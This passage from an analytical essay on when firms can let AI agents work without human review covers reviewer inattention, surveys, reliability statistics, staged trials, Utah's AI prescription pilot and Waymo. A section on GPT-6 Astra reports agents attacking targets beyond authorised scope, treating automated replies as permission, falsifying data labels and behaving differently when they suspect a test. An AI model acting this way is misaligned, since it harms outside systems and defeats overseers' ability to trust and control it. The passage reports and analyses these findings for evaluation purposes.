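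Kwa also warns that halving the number of interventions an agent needs may not halve the human time it takes up, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated. Anthropic's engineers intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a commentary on the company's data. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention took 64% longer in December, the engineers spent as much time per session on interventions as they had in August, although they may well have got more done.

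### Reviewers miss more when errors are rare

We have so far assumed that d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, is constant. In practice it may fall as the agent improves, because a reviewer who rarely finds errors stops looking carefully. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but the share of errors its reviewers catch falls from 80% to 40%. The share of cases in which an error reaches customers then rises from 2% to 2.4%, even though the agent makes fewer errors.

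Psychologists found this kind of decline long before language models existed. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary, reviews some of their work. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, people watching a clock for rare signals missed many more of them after the first half hour. In a 1999 flight-simulation study, people with an automated warning aid that was usually correct missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, while people without the aid missed 3%.

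Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about AI agents. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

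These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for other kinds of review. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who clicked through fastest may also have seen the most requests, which would make the decline during a session look steeper. Approving a single command also takes only a moment, whereas someone who reviews a refund or a contract is expected to read it. Still, a firm that assumes its reviewers catch 80% of errors should test that assumption by planting a few errors.

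Ordinary use of Claude Code is consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless, and users may reject a safe plan simply because they want something else. The commentary also cites a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use and written comments fell by 22%. Reviewers may have become less careful, the code may have improved, or both.

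Under the break-even rule, a firm with inattentive reviewers can drop review at a higher error rate. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the $500 job, the threshold doubles from 2.6% to 5.2%. The threshold rises because review has become less useful, not because the agent has become safer, so the firm may need a better check instead of none.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, checks each action before it takes effect. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Human testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught by just 0.6 percentage points. The 89% doesn't account for harmless commands that a classifier may block, and Anthropic published it to support a change to its own product. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems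 themselves.

### Human error as the yardstick

People doing the same work also make mistakes, and often nobody reviews their work. If a firm lets its staff settle refunds unchecked and they get 3% wrong, it has already accepted a 3% error rate for that job. Under the rule above, if each error costs $500, the firm should review an agent with a 3% error rate, and it should review its staff too. A firm that rejects this conclusion probably thinks that an error costs less or a review costs more than assumed here.

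An AI agent and a human clerk can have the same error rate but cause different losses. A clerk who misreads a rule can be corrected and handles perhaps 50 cases a day, while an agent that makes the same mistake repeats it in every case it gets. The agent's errors may also be stranger, which makes them harder for customers or colleagues to notice. A firm should compare total losses, but it can do so only if it has measured how often its own staff are wrong, and many firms never have.

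METR's data show how much such a comparison depends on the people chosen. GPT-5 has a longer 50% horizon than METR's human testers, but the testers' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. On the fitted curves, GPT-5 is more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

Claude Opus 4.5's curve is almost parallel to the human one, and the two cross at a task length of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That would make the model more reliable than people at every length of task anyone will attempt, but the result depends on the human curve's prediction that people complete only 22% of 16-hour tasks. If people completed 50% of them, the crossing point would drop to 36 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and from over seven hours to 39 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

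The higher human success rate is plausible. METR has acknowledged that its testers lacked strong incentives to finish, and Kwa says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. They were also new to the projects, unlike a firm's own staff. On METR's curve, people fail more than 40% of one-hour tasks, and an employer would not leave workers with that failure rate unsupervised. So beating the testers doesn't show that a model is fit for unsupervised use. The comparisons do suggest that people are less reliable on long, unfamiliar tasks than an employer who demands 99% reliability from an agent may assume. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better against either standard.

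### What firms allowed in 2026

Firms appeared to become much less willing to drop human review between July and August 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a VentureBeat survey about changes to production systems, the live systems a business runs on. In August, 56% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said that they allowed some changes on the basis of automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The 56% included 32% who already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

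The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Each survey drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August group included more people with the final say on AI purchases, but that doesn't explain the drop, since the share also fell among them, from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the groups might explain it. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is implausibly fast for the whole market. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports an earlier wave of 157 firms, in which two thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were preparing to, so the share rose before it fell.

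Even if the drop was real, it was a drop in users' opinion of agents. Agents are very unlikely to have become much less reliable in a month, though their users may have learned of failures they hadn't known about. Plumb reports that 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release had seen at least one pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. This is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it isn't an error rate, because a firm with one failure in a million cases counts the same as a firm with thousands of failures.

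The answers to other surveys vary widely with the question. In July 2025, 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes alone, according to a survey of 603 business and technology leaders sponsored by two technology vendors (Lichtenberg, 2025). A year later, 98% of business leaders told the cloud consultancy Caylent that they would let agents change production systems if the right safeguards were in place (Millares, 2026). Nearly anyone can agree to the second statement, because each respondent decides what the "right" safeguards are.

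Survey questions about current practice are more informative. ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* reports that people still verified about seven in ten decisions made by agents, according to a survey of 919 senior leaders by Dynatrace, a monitoring company. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* describes a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals about managing computer networks. AI acted on its own for 28.5% of respondents, up from the usual 20% or so in earlier surveys. For 60%, it recommended an action that a person had to trigger.

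Review is sometimes incomplete because firms lack the time for it. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work*, based on a survey of 400 executives in July and August 2026, found that only 24% of organisations could evaluate everything their data-analysis agents produced. Most of the rest chose what to check by risk, or checked when they had resources to spare. Choosing by risk follows the break-even rule, but checking only when resources allow means that some output is used unsupervised without anyone having decided that it should be. More than half of the teams in Splunk's survey had no way to measure whether their agents correctly identified the causes of faults, so they could not have applied the rule.

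### Human callers behind Meta's Muse

Some companies have people take over from the agent when it is likely to fail. Muse, Meta's personal assistant, can telephone businesses to book a haircut or ask for a price. In September 2026 Meta tested having human contractors place some of the calls, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. Meta turned the feature on for half of its employees, then withdrew it after complaints about privacy and poor disclosure. A Meta vice-president wrote that, in some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, compared with a "lower percentage" for the AI.

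Without that lower percentage, nobody can calculate how far the agent was from replacing the callers. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI* adds that it was unclear how often people handled the calls, and that Muse had completed at least one difficult customer-service call by itself. Some calls failed for reasons other than model error. One employee said that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI. A more accurate model wouldn't solve that problem, but a firm choosing between the agent and a person still has to count such a call as a failure, because the user's errand wasn't done.

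Human callers also made errors. An employee who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill read in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. Others worried that private information could leak to call centres. Such problems with human involvement are easily left out of c, the price of a review.

Google had used the same kind of backup for Duplex, an earlier system for booking appointments by phone. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that in 2019 a person started about a quarter of Duplex calls and had to step in on 15% of the calls the AI started. The AI therefore completed about 64% of calls without human help. There may still have been progress by 2026, because Duplex handled only a few narrow kinds of call, whereas Muse's users could ask it to haggle over a bill.

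### How users of Claude Code grant autonomy

In a February 2026 study of usage records, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when something looked wrong.

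Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust and argues that users give models less freedom than the models can handle.

The records support the first claim better than the second. Users may turn on automatic approval out of impatience as much as trust, especially since Claude Code then asked about every action by default. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. People who had completed 750 sessions were also those for whom the agent worked well, because dissatisfied users would have stopped earlier. If reviewers miss most of the dangerous commands they see, a long record of uneventful approvals is weak evidence that the agent made no serious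 mistakes.

Most of what agents did carried little risk. Anthropic estimated that 73% of agents' actions on its public programming interface involved a person in some way, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. But at that rate, if irreversible actions were evenly spread, an agent that took 100 actions per job would take at least one in more than half of its jobs. To save time without taking on that risk, a user could keep reviewing irreversible actions and approve the rest automatically.

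## How much evidence unsupervised use needs

A firm that wants to show that an agent's error rate is below 1% has to watch it handle about 300 different cases without a mistake. Suppose the agent fails on a share f of cases, independently. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would take unusual luck, so the firm can rule out a failure rate of f with 95% confidence. The highest rate it can't rule out is the one that makes the expression equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

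95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

The table shows how many trials this takes, and how long a refund desk with 200 requests a day would need to collect them.

| Success rate to show | Trials, with no failures | Trials, with one failure | Time for the clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 1.5 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 15 days |
| 99.975% | about 12,000 | about 19,000 | 2 months |
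| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | over 4 years |

The third row is the break-even rate for the job in which an uncaught error costs $50,000. The second and fourth rows are the ends of the range that Rabanser and colleagues suggest for high-stakes autonomous work.

A test that permits no failures will often reject good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half as often as the firm allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. For an agent that fails 0.1% of the time, the chance is 74%. A test of 473 cases that permits one failure is fairer, because the same two agents would pass it 32% and 92% of the time.

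But the firm has to choose the length in advance. If it plans 299 cases and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension raises that pass rate. A stopping rule can save effort if the tester fixes it beforehand and accounts for checking the results repeatedly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

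### Why repeats don't count

The calculation assumes that every trial is a new draw from the work the agent will do. Agent A, which always fails the same kinds of request, would get a perfect score on a kind it can handle, however many times the tester repeated it. Repeating a case is a useful way to measure how consistent the agent is on that case, but it doesn't measure how the agent performs on cases the tester left out.

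Suppose a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees 300 successes. If the agent's result never varies within a task, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. Most agents are less extreme than that. The formula for judges with correlated errors gives a rough guide here too. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between them, N runs are worth

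N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the limit is about 5.5%. The true correlation may well be higher, given how often METR's agents had the same result in every run of a task.

Cases can also look different and still be near-repeats. Three hundred refund requests from the week after a sale might mostly concern the same faulty kettle. A firm should therefore draw its cases at random from several months of work, including tasks that come up only at the end of a quarter.

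This arithmetic fits METR's estimate that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Six bands would need about 1,800 tasks, and METR's current suite has 228. If 1% of the answer keys wrongly rejected correct work, a perfect agent would have only a 5% chance of passing all 299 tasks, so faulty keys would have to be far rarer than 1%.

A lenient grader causes the opposite problem. If it notices only a share s of the failures, the recorded failure rate is s × f, and the limit becomes

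95% upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If a grader misses half the errors, the firm needs twice as many clean trials. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If a firm's reviewers caught errors at that rate, it would need about 2,200 clean trials instead of the 299 it would need if they caught every error.

### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 showed that the testing required quickly becomes infeasible for software on which lives depend. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets as low as one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need more than three centuries.

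Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. Today's language models make correlated errors, which is a good reason to take this objection seriously.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a long clean record should lead someone to expect. A simple version of their argument starts from complete ignorance and treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m will also be clean is

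(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. So after 299 clean refunds, the chance that the next 299 will all be clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next 29,900 will all be clean is only 1%.

People who build a system are rarely so ignorant about it. Suppose a firm has good grounds, such as a mathematical proof that might contain a mistake, to think there is an even chance that a component can't fail. If it can fail, the firm still considers every failure rate equally likely. After 299 clean trials, the chance that the component can't fail is 300/301, and there is a more than 99% chance that the next 29,900 cases will all be clean. Without the earlier evidence, the same trials would put that chance at about 1%.

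Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining different kinds of evidence can establish higher reliability. But they thought the gain was too small for the most critical software, because each kind of evidence is weak when the required reliability is that high, and nobody knows how to justify a strong enough starting belief. This seems true of language models too. No one can point to a feature of a model's design that makes failure impossible, and a good record on similar work supports a belief that its failure rate is low, but not that it is zero.

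Simple mechanisms around the model have better prospects. Samani and Atkeson describe three kinds that block critical errors whatever the model produces. A validator checks a plan before anyone uses it, a filter changes a dangerous action as the system carries it out, and a monitor hands control to a fallback when the system gets close to a violation. Each works only under certain conditions. For example, the filter stops only violations that its model of the world can predict, and the monitor must act early enough for the fallback to work.

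A refund desk can use a simpler check. If the payment system rejects any refund above $200 that lacks a manager's code, the agent can't pay out $50,000, and the firm can confirm this by reading a few lines of code. Showing it by testing would take about 12,000 cases without a failure. Testing is adequate for ordinary mistakes, since 299 cases are two days' work. The 1993 argument is a serious obstacle only where a failure is both severe and impossible to block.

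### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to learn more from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated how likely each request was to produce a given bad response, instead of running it once and recording whether it did. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the bad response almost certainly won't do so in a single run, but estimating that chance still gives information about the risk.

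The method then extrapolates from the riskiest requests. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 100 have a failure probability above one in a million, ten are above one in 100,000, and one is above one in 10,000. Requests become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in failure probability. If that pattern continues, 10,000 requests will include about one with a failure probability above one in 1,000, and a million will include about one that fails at least a tenth of the time. Running each of the original 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

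Jones and colleagues reported that they could forecast several kinds of undesirable behaviour this way at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. That is a large gain over the 3/n rule, but it requires the extra assumption that the trend continues. The tester also has to name the failure in advance and draw the test requests from the same source as the real ones. A firm could use the method to estimate how often its agent will reveal a customer's address, but not to discover a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

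OpenAI tested this more directly by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra produce that turn with simulated tools. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports that a monitoring model flagged 34 of these runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs are independent and the monitor is accurate, the 95% upper limit for Astra's rate is about 0.08%. At 0.063%, a team running 200 such tasks a day would see one flagged run about every eight days.

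Unlike most benchmarks, the replay uses real requests, but the simulation isn't perfect. A judge that saw the original and replayed versions side by side mistook Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would have done so 50% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. The monitor can also miss things. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a comparison between models and a guide to risk inside the company.

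### When a clean result doesn't carry over

Two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within the limits of its task gave opposite results in September 2026. OpenAI designed its test after its agents broke out of an evaluation in July and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Fast Company Middle East, the test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. AISI based its test on recent cases in which agents had interfered with real open-source projects. It simulated hard security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives AISI's results.

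| | OpenAI's test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Going beyond the authorised target | Completing an attack on targets outside the exercise |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 6.3% |

The two tests even rank the models in opposite orders. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's results would conclude that the new model had solved the problem, but AISI's results alone would suggest that it was several times worse than the old one.

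Both results can be correct, because the tests tried to induce failures in different ways. OpenAI's test repeated a pattern that had already caused an incident, so the company had good reason to train against it. Six days after publishing its card, OpenAI revised it to explain how the test relates to the model's training and to the incident, and to warn that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

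The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. In earlier AISI figures included in OpenAI's card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It is unclear why the 12% is so much lower than the 29.2% that AISI published later. Two failures in 500 put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.3%, which is a great improvement but not a guarantee. Astra also often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its own judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

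Neither test shows how often the public version would do this. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, and OpenAI states that its figure for Sol is for the model without its production safeguards. AISI says it disables such safeguards in its cyber tests to assess a model's maximum capability. The main limitation of AISI's result is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and was sometimes right, so it might have behaved better if the targets had been real. But agents from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that nothing is at stake does little to protect real systems.

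A smaller example in the same card shows the effect of a single change more clearly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, the second result puts the failure rate below 0.015%, and the rate without the explanation was more than eleven times that limit. Depending on the reasoning setting, 41% to 51% of Astra's samples showed signs that the model suspected a test, and Apollo regards the low rates it measured as weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

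Differences between kinds of work can be larger still. METR reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for tasks that require reading a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The 3/n rule accounts for the chance that a sample happens to contain few failures, but not for differences between the test and the job. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but that claim is reliable only for situations like the ones OpenAI tested.

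### A staged trial

The surest way to make the test resemble the job is to test on the job, in stages that limit the damage. The refund desk with 200 requests a day could start by having the agent record what it would do with each request, while the staff settle the requests without seeing its answers. At this stage the agent's mistakes can't affect customers, and its answers can't influence the staff.

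When the agent and the staff disagree at this stage, either may be wrong. If the staff err on 3% of requests and the agent on 1%, they will disagree on about 4%, and staff errors will cause three quarters of those disagreements. A senior employee should therefore settle every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. The firm should also check a sample of the agreements, since the agent and the staff may have misread the same rule. Silent running works less well for conversations, because if the agent would have asked a different question than the staff did, nobody knows what the customer would have replied.

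In the next stage, the agent does the work and a person approves each result before it takes effect. This tests what silent running can't, such as how customers respond. Reviewers may approve results out of habit, so the firm should plant some errors and use the share that reviewers catch as s in the formula above.

After enough clean cases, the firm moves to sampled review, in which results take effect immediately and a person checks a random tenth of them afterwards. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks the odd-looking cases will miss errors that look normal. At 20 checks a day, 299 clean cases take 15 days. If the agent errs on 1% of requests, about 27 unchecked errors will reach customers in that time, so this stage suits only work where the firm can tolerate such errors.

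After full release, the firm keeps checking a smaller sample and adds a stopping rule. It could, for example, return to full review if it finds four or more errors in the last 100 cases it checked. If the true error rate is 1%, any given 100 cases have a 2% chance of triggering the rule. If the rate jumps to 5%, the next 100 have a 74% chance. But at 20 checks a day, those 100 cases take five days to collect, and by then about 50 customers will have received the wrong refund. If that is too slow, the firm has to check more cases a day. Whatever the sample size, the firm should also stop unsupervised use immediately after a single error of a kind it had thought impossible.

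The firm can use Littlewood and Strigini's result to decide how fast to expand. If 300 cases without an error give even odds of no errors in the next 300, the test can't justify going straight from 300 cases to 30,000. Increasing the volume in steps, with a check after each, keeps the number of new cases in proportion to the number already handled without error.

Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues recommend a similar gate in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US standards agency. An agent would have to meet thresholds for all four parts of reliability before it moved from isolated testing to live use. They would set the thresholds higher for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. They also advise firms to record which kind of reliability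 failed in each incident, as aviation does with its reporting system.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying something close to this with prescriptions. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews them for patients with chronic conditions. The system asks the patient questions, reviews the prescription history, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections.

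Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI may approve renewals in that class on its own. Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery* adds that sampling, audits and after-the-fact review by clinicians continue after that. Counting each class separately is sensible, because success with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence of reliability with antidepressants. But 250 reviews without an error only put the error rate below 1.2%, which may be too high for a drug that can do serious harm.

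The company's evidence before the launch was a comparison with physicians in 500 urgent-care cases, where its treatment plans matched theirs 99.2% of the time. There were four mismatches, which puts the upper limit on the mismatch rate at about 1.8%. The company did the comparison itself, and the cases involved treating new complaints, which is a different task from renewing old prescriptions.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the results Utah published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought 69% of those referrals were appropriate and the rest overcautious.

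Out of 1,000 cases, physicians thought that about 258 needed more than a routine renewal. The AI referred 193 of these, or three quarters, and would have renewed the other 65 unchecked. It also referred 87 cases that physicians considered routine. By the formula for a simple flag, its discrimination is about 0.82. That is better than GPT-5.5's 0.72 on the airline desk, but well below what unsupervised use would require if every missed case were an error.

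Many of the disagreements probably weren't errors. One physician might ask for a blood test out of caution before renewing a prescription that another would renew without one. Having two physicians review the same cases independently would show how much disagreement is normal, and without that comparison we can't tell whether 9% is high. But the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not have known about it either, and the case would count as agreement despite the error. Agreement is also only a proxy for whether patients come to harm, which is what matters, and harm from a wrong renewal may take months to appear.

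In April the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's suspension, saying that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch and that renewals require clinical judgement. Utah's AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every recommendation. That review addresses the immediate worry about safety, but it means that the five-month results come from supervised use. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned about unclear accountability for injuries and about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received. Scope creep is a problem for the 250-case rule, because a system's record before a change doesn't establish its reliability afterwards.

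The programme has grown regardless. In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled it didn't plan to intervene, although doctors remained wary. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reported that by October the state's pilots involved four companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The stages are well designed, but the published results so far support only continuing the first one, with better measurement.

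### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has much stronger evidence for a different kind of AI. It also went through stages, first with a safety driver at the wheel and then without one. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars to those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

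This evidence avoids most of the weaknesses of Utah's. It measures harm directly instead of agreement with an expert. A serious crash usually leaves a record even if nobody at the company was paying attention, so s is close to 1. The comparison is with people doing the same job, and the miles came from unsupervised use on ordinary streets.

One reason for caution is that Waymo employees wrote the study, though the company publishes its crash data for others to check. Another is that human crash rates come largely from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the rates need adjusting. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, avoided this problem by counting insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo also decides where its cars drive, and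 staff can guide a car remotely when its software can't resolve a situation, so the results describe the whole service, not just the driving software.

By the 3/n rule, 56.7 million miles are too few to show that Waymo's cars cause no more deaths than human drivers, who in the US cause a little over one per 100 million miles. In a 2016 RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than that. Serious injuries are more common, so the evidence on them arrived much sooner. If Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries, it is reasonable to expect them to cause fewer deaths too, but that is an inference from the kind of related evidence Littlewood and Strigini discussed.

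Waymo could gather this record only by putting driverless cars on the road, so it had to justify the first driverless miles with supervised driving, simulation and engineering arguments. A firm with an office agent is in the same position on a smaller scale, but it also has to find failures by checking the agent's work, because a wrong refund or a bad contract clause doesn't lead to a police report the way a crash can.

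### Evidence for a named task

Suppose the task is to settle refund requests at the desk with 200 a day. An ordinary uncaught error costs $500, which puts the break-even error rate at 2.6% as before, and a very rare one could cost $50,000. A sceptic should accept unsupervised use if the firm can produce the following:

- a description, written before the trial, of which requests the agent may settle, what counts as an error and which errors are intolerable;
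- at least 114 different requests, drawn at random from several months of real work, that the agent settled without an error, or 181 with one error, with the test length fixed in advance;
- a separate count for each kind of request that behaves differently, such as refunds in a foreign currency;
- the share of planted errors that the graders caught, with the number of requests increased to match;
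- results on reworded requests, altered data formats, failing tools and vague instructions, including some tests designed by people outside the firm and its supplier;
- a block outside the model that prevents the $50,000 error, with its own test, or else about 12,000 clean cases;
- the error rate of the firm's own staff on the same requests, graded in the same way by someone who didn't know who had settled them;
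- a period of sampled review in which results took effect, with the errors found and what they cost;
- a stopping rule, a named person who applies it, and a rehearsal showing how quickly the firm can switch the agent off;
- the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools that produced the record, since a replacement would need evidence of its own.

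## What can be known a year ahead

A firm that approves an AI agent to issue refunds unsupervised today will probably be using a different model in a year, most likely one that makes fewer mistakes.

### How long a model stays available

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In September it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding product Codex on 14 October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Jin (2026), in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, points out that users move to another model automatically and should check their saved settings, agents, scheduled tasks and scripts. If someone set up a weekly report in September and tested it carefully, by late October it could be written by a model they had never tried on that task.

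ChatGPT models are now often retired this soon after release. The retirement dates in the table come from OpenAI's announcements (2026) and help pages, and from The Decoder for o3 and GPT-4.5.

| Model | Released | Date set for leaving ChatGPT | Time in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months |
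| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 months |

Firms that reach a model through the API, OpenAI's interface for programmers, can keep it for longer. GPT-5.5 remained available there. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster timeline. So a firm that approves a model today can count on it for half of the coming year. Versions often last longer. Those listed in OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for shutdown on 23 July 2026 were 16 to 19 months old, judging by the dates in their names.

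Once a model is no longer available, nobody can test it against its successor. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it recalculated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to their tools, and some were too far behind to affect the trend (METR, 2026). A firm should therefore test the old and new versions side by side while it still has access to both.

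### Changes under the same name

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to write more naturally and use fewer long bulleted lists. Most users would welcome this change, but it could break a program that expects a bulleted list. OpenAI also removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from two versions of GPT-5.5.

Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September, although the model itself had not changed. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese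 characters into English answers. The third, a mismatch in arithmetic precision, could make the system drop the most probable next word.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer's checks would probably have missed it too, because misrouting 0.8% of requests would have added less than one error per 100 cases checked, even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer.

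*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) documented larger changes by giving the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about as good as guessing, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks.

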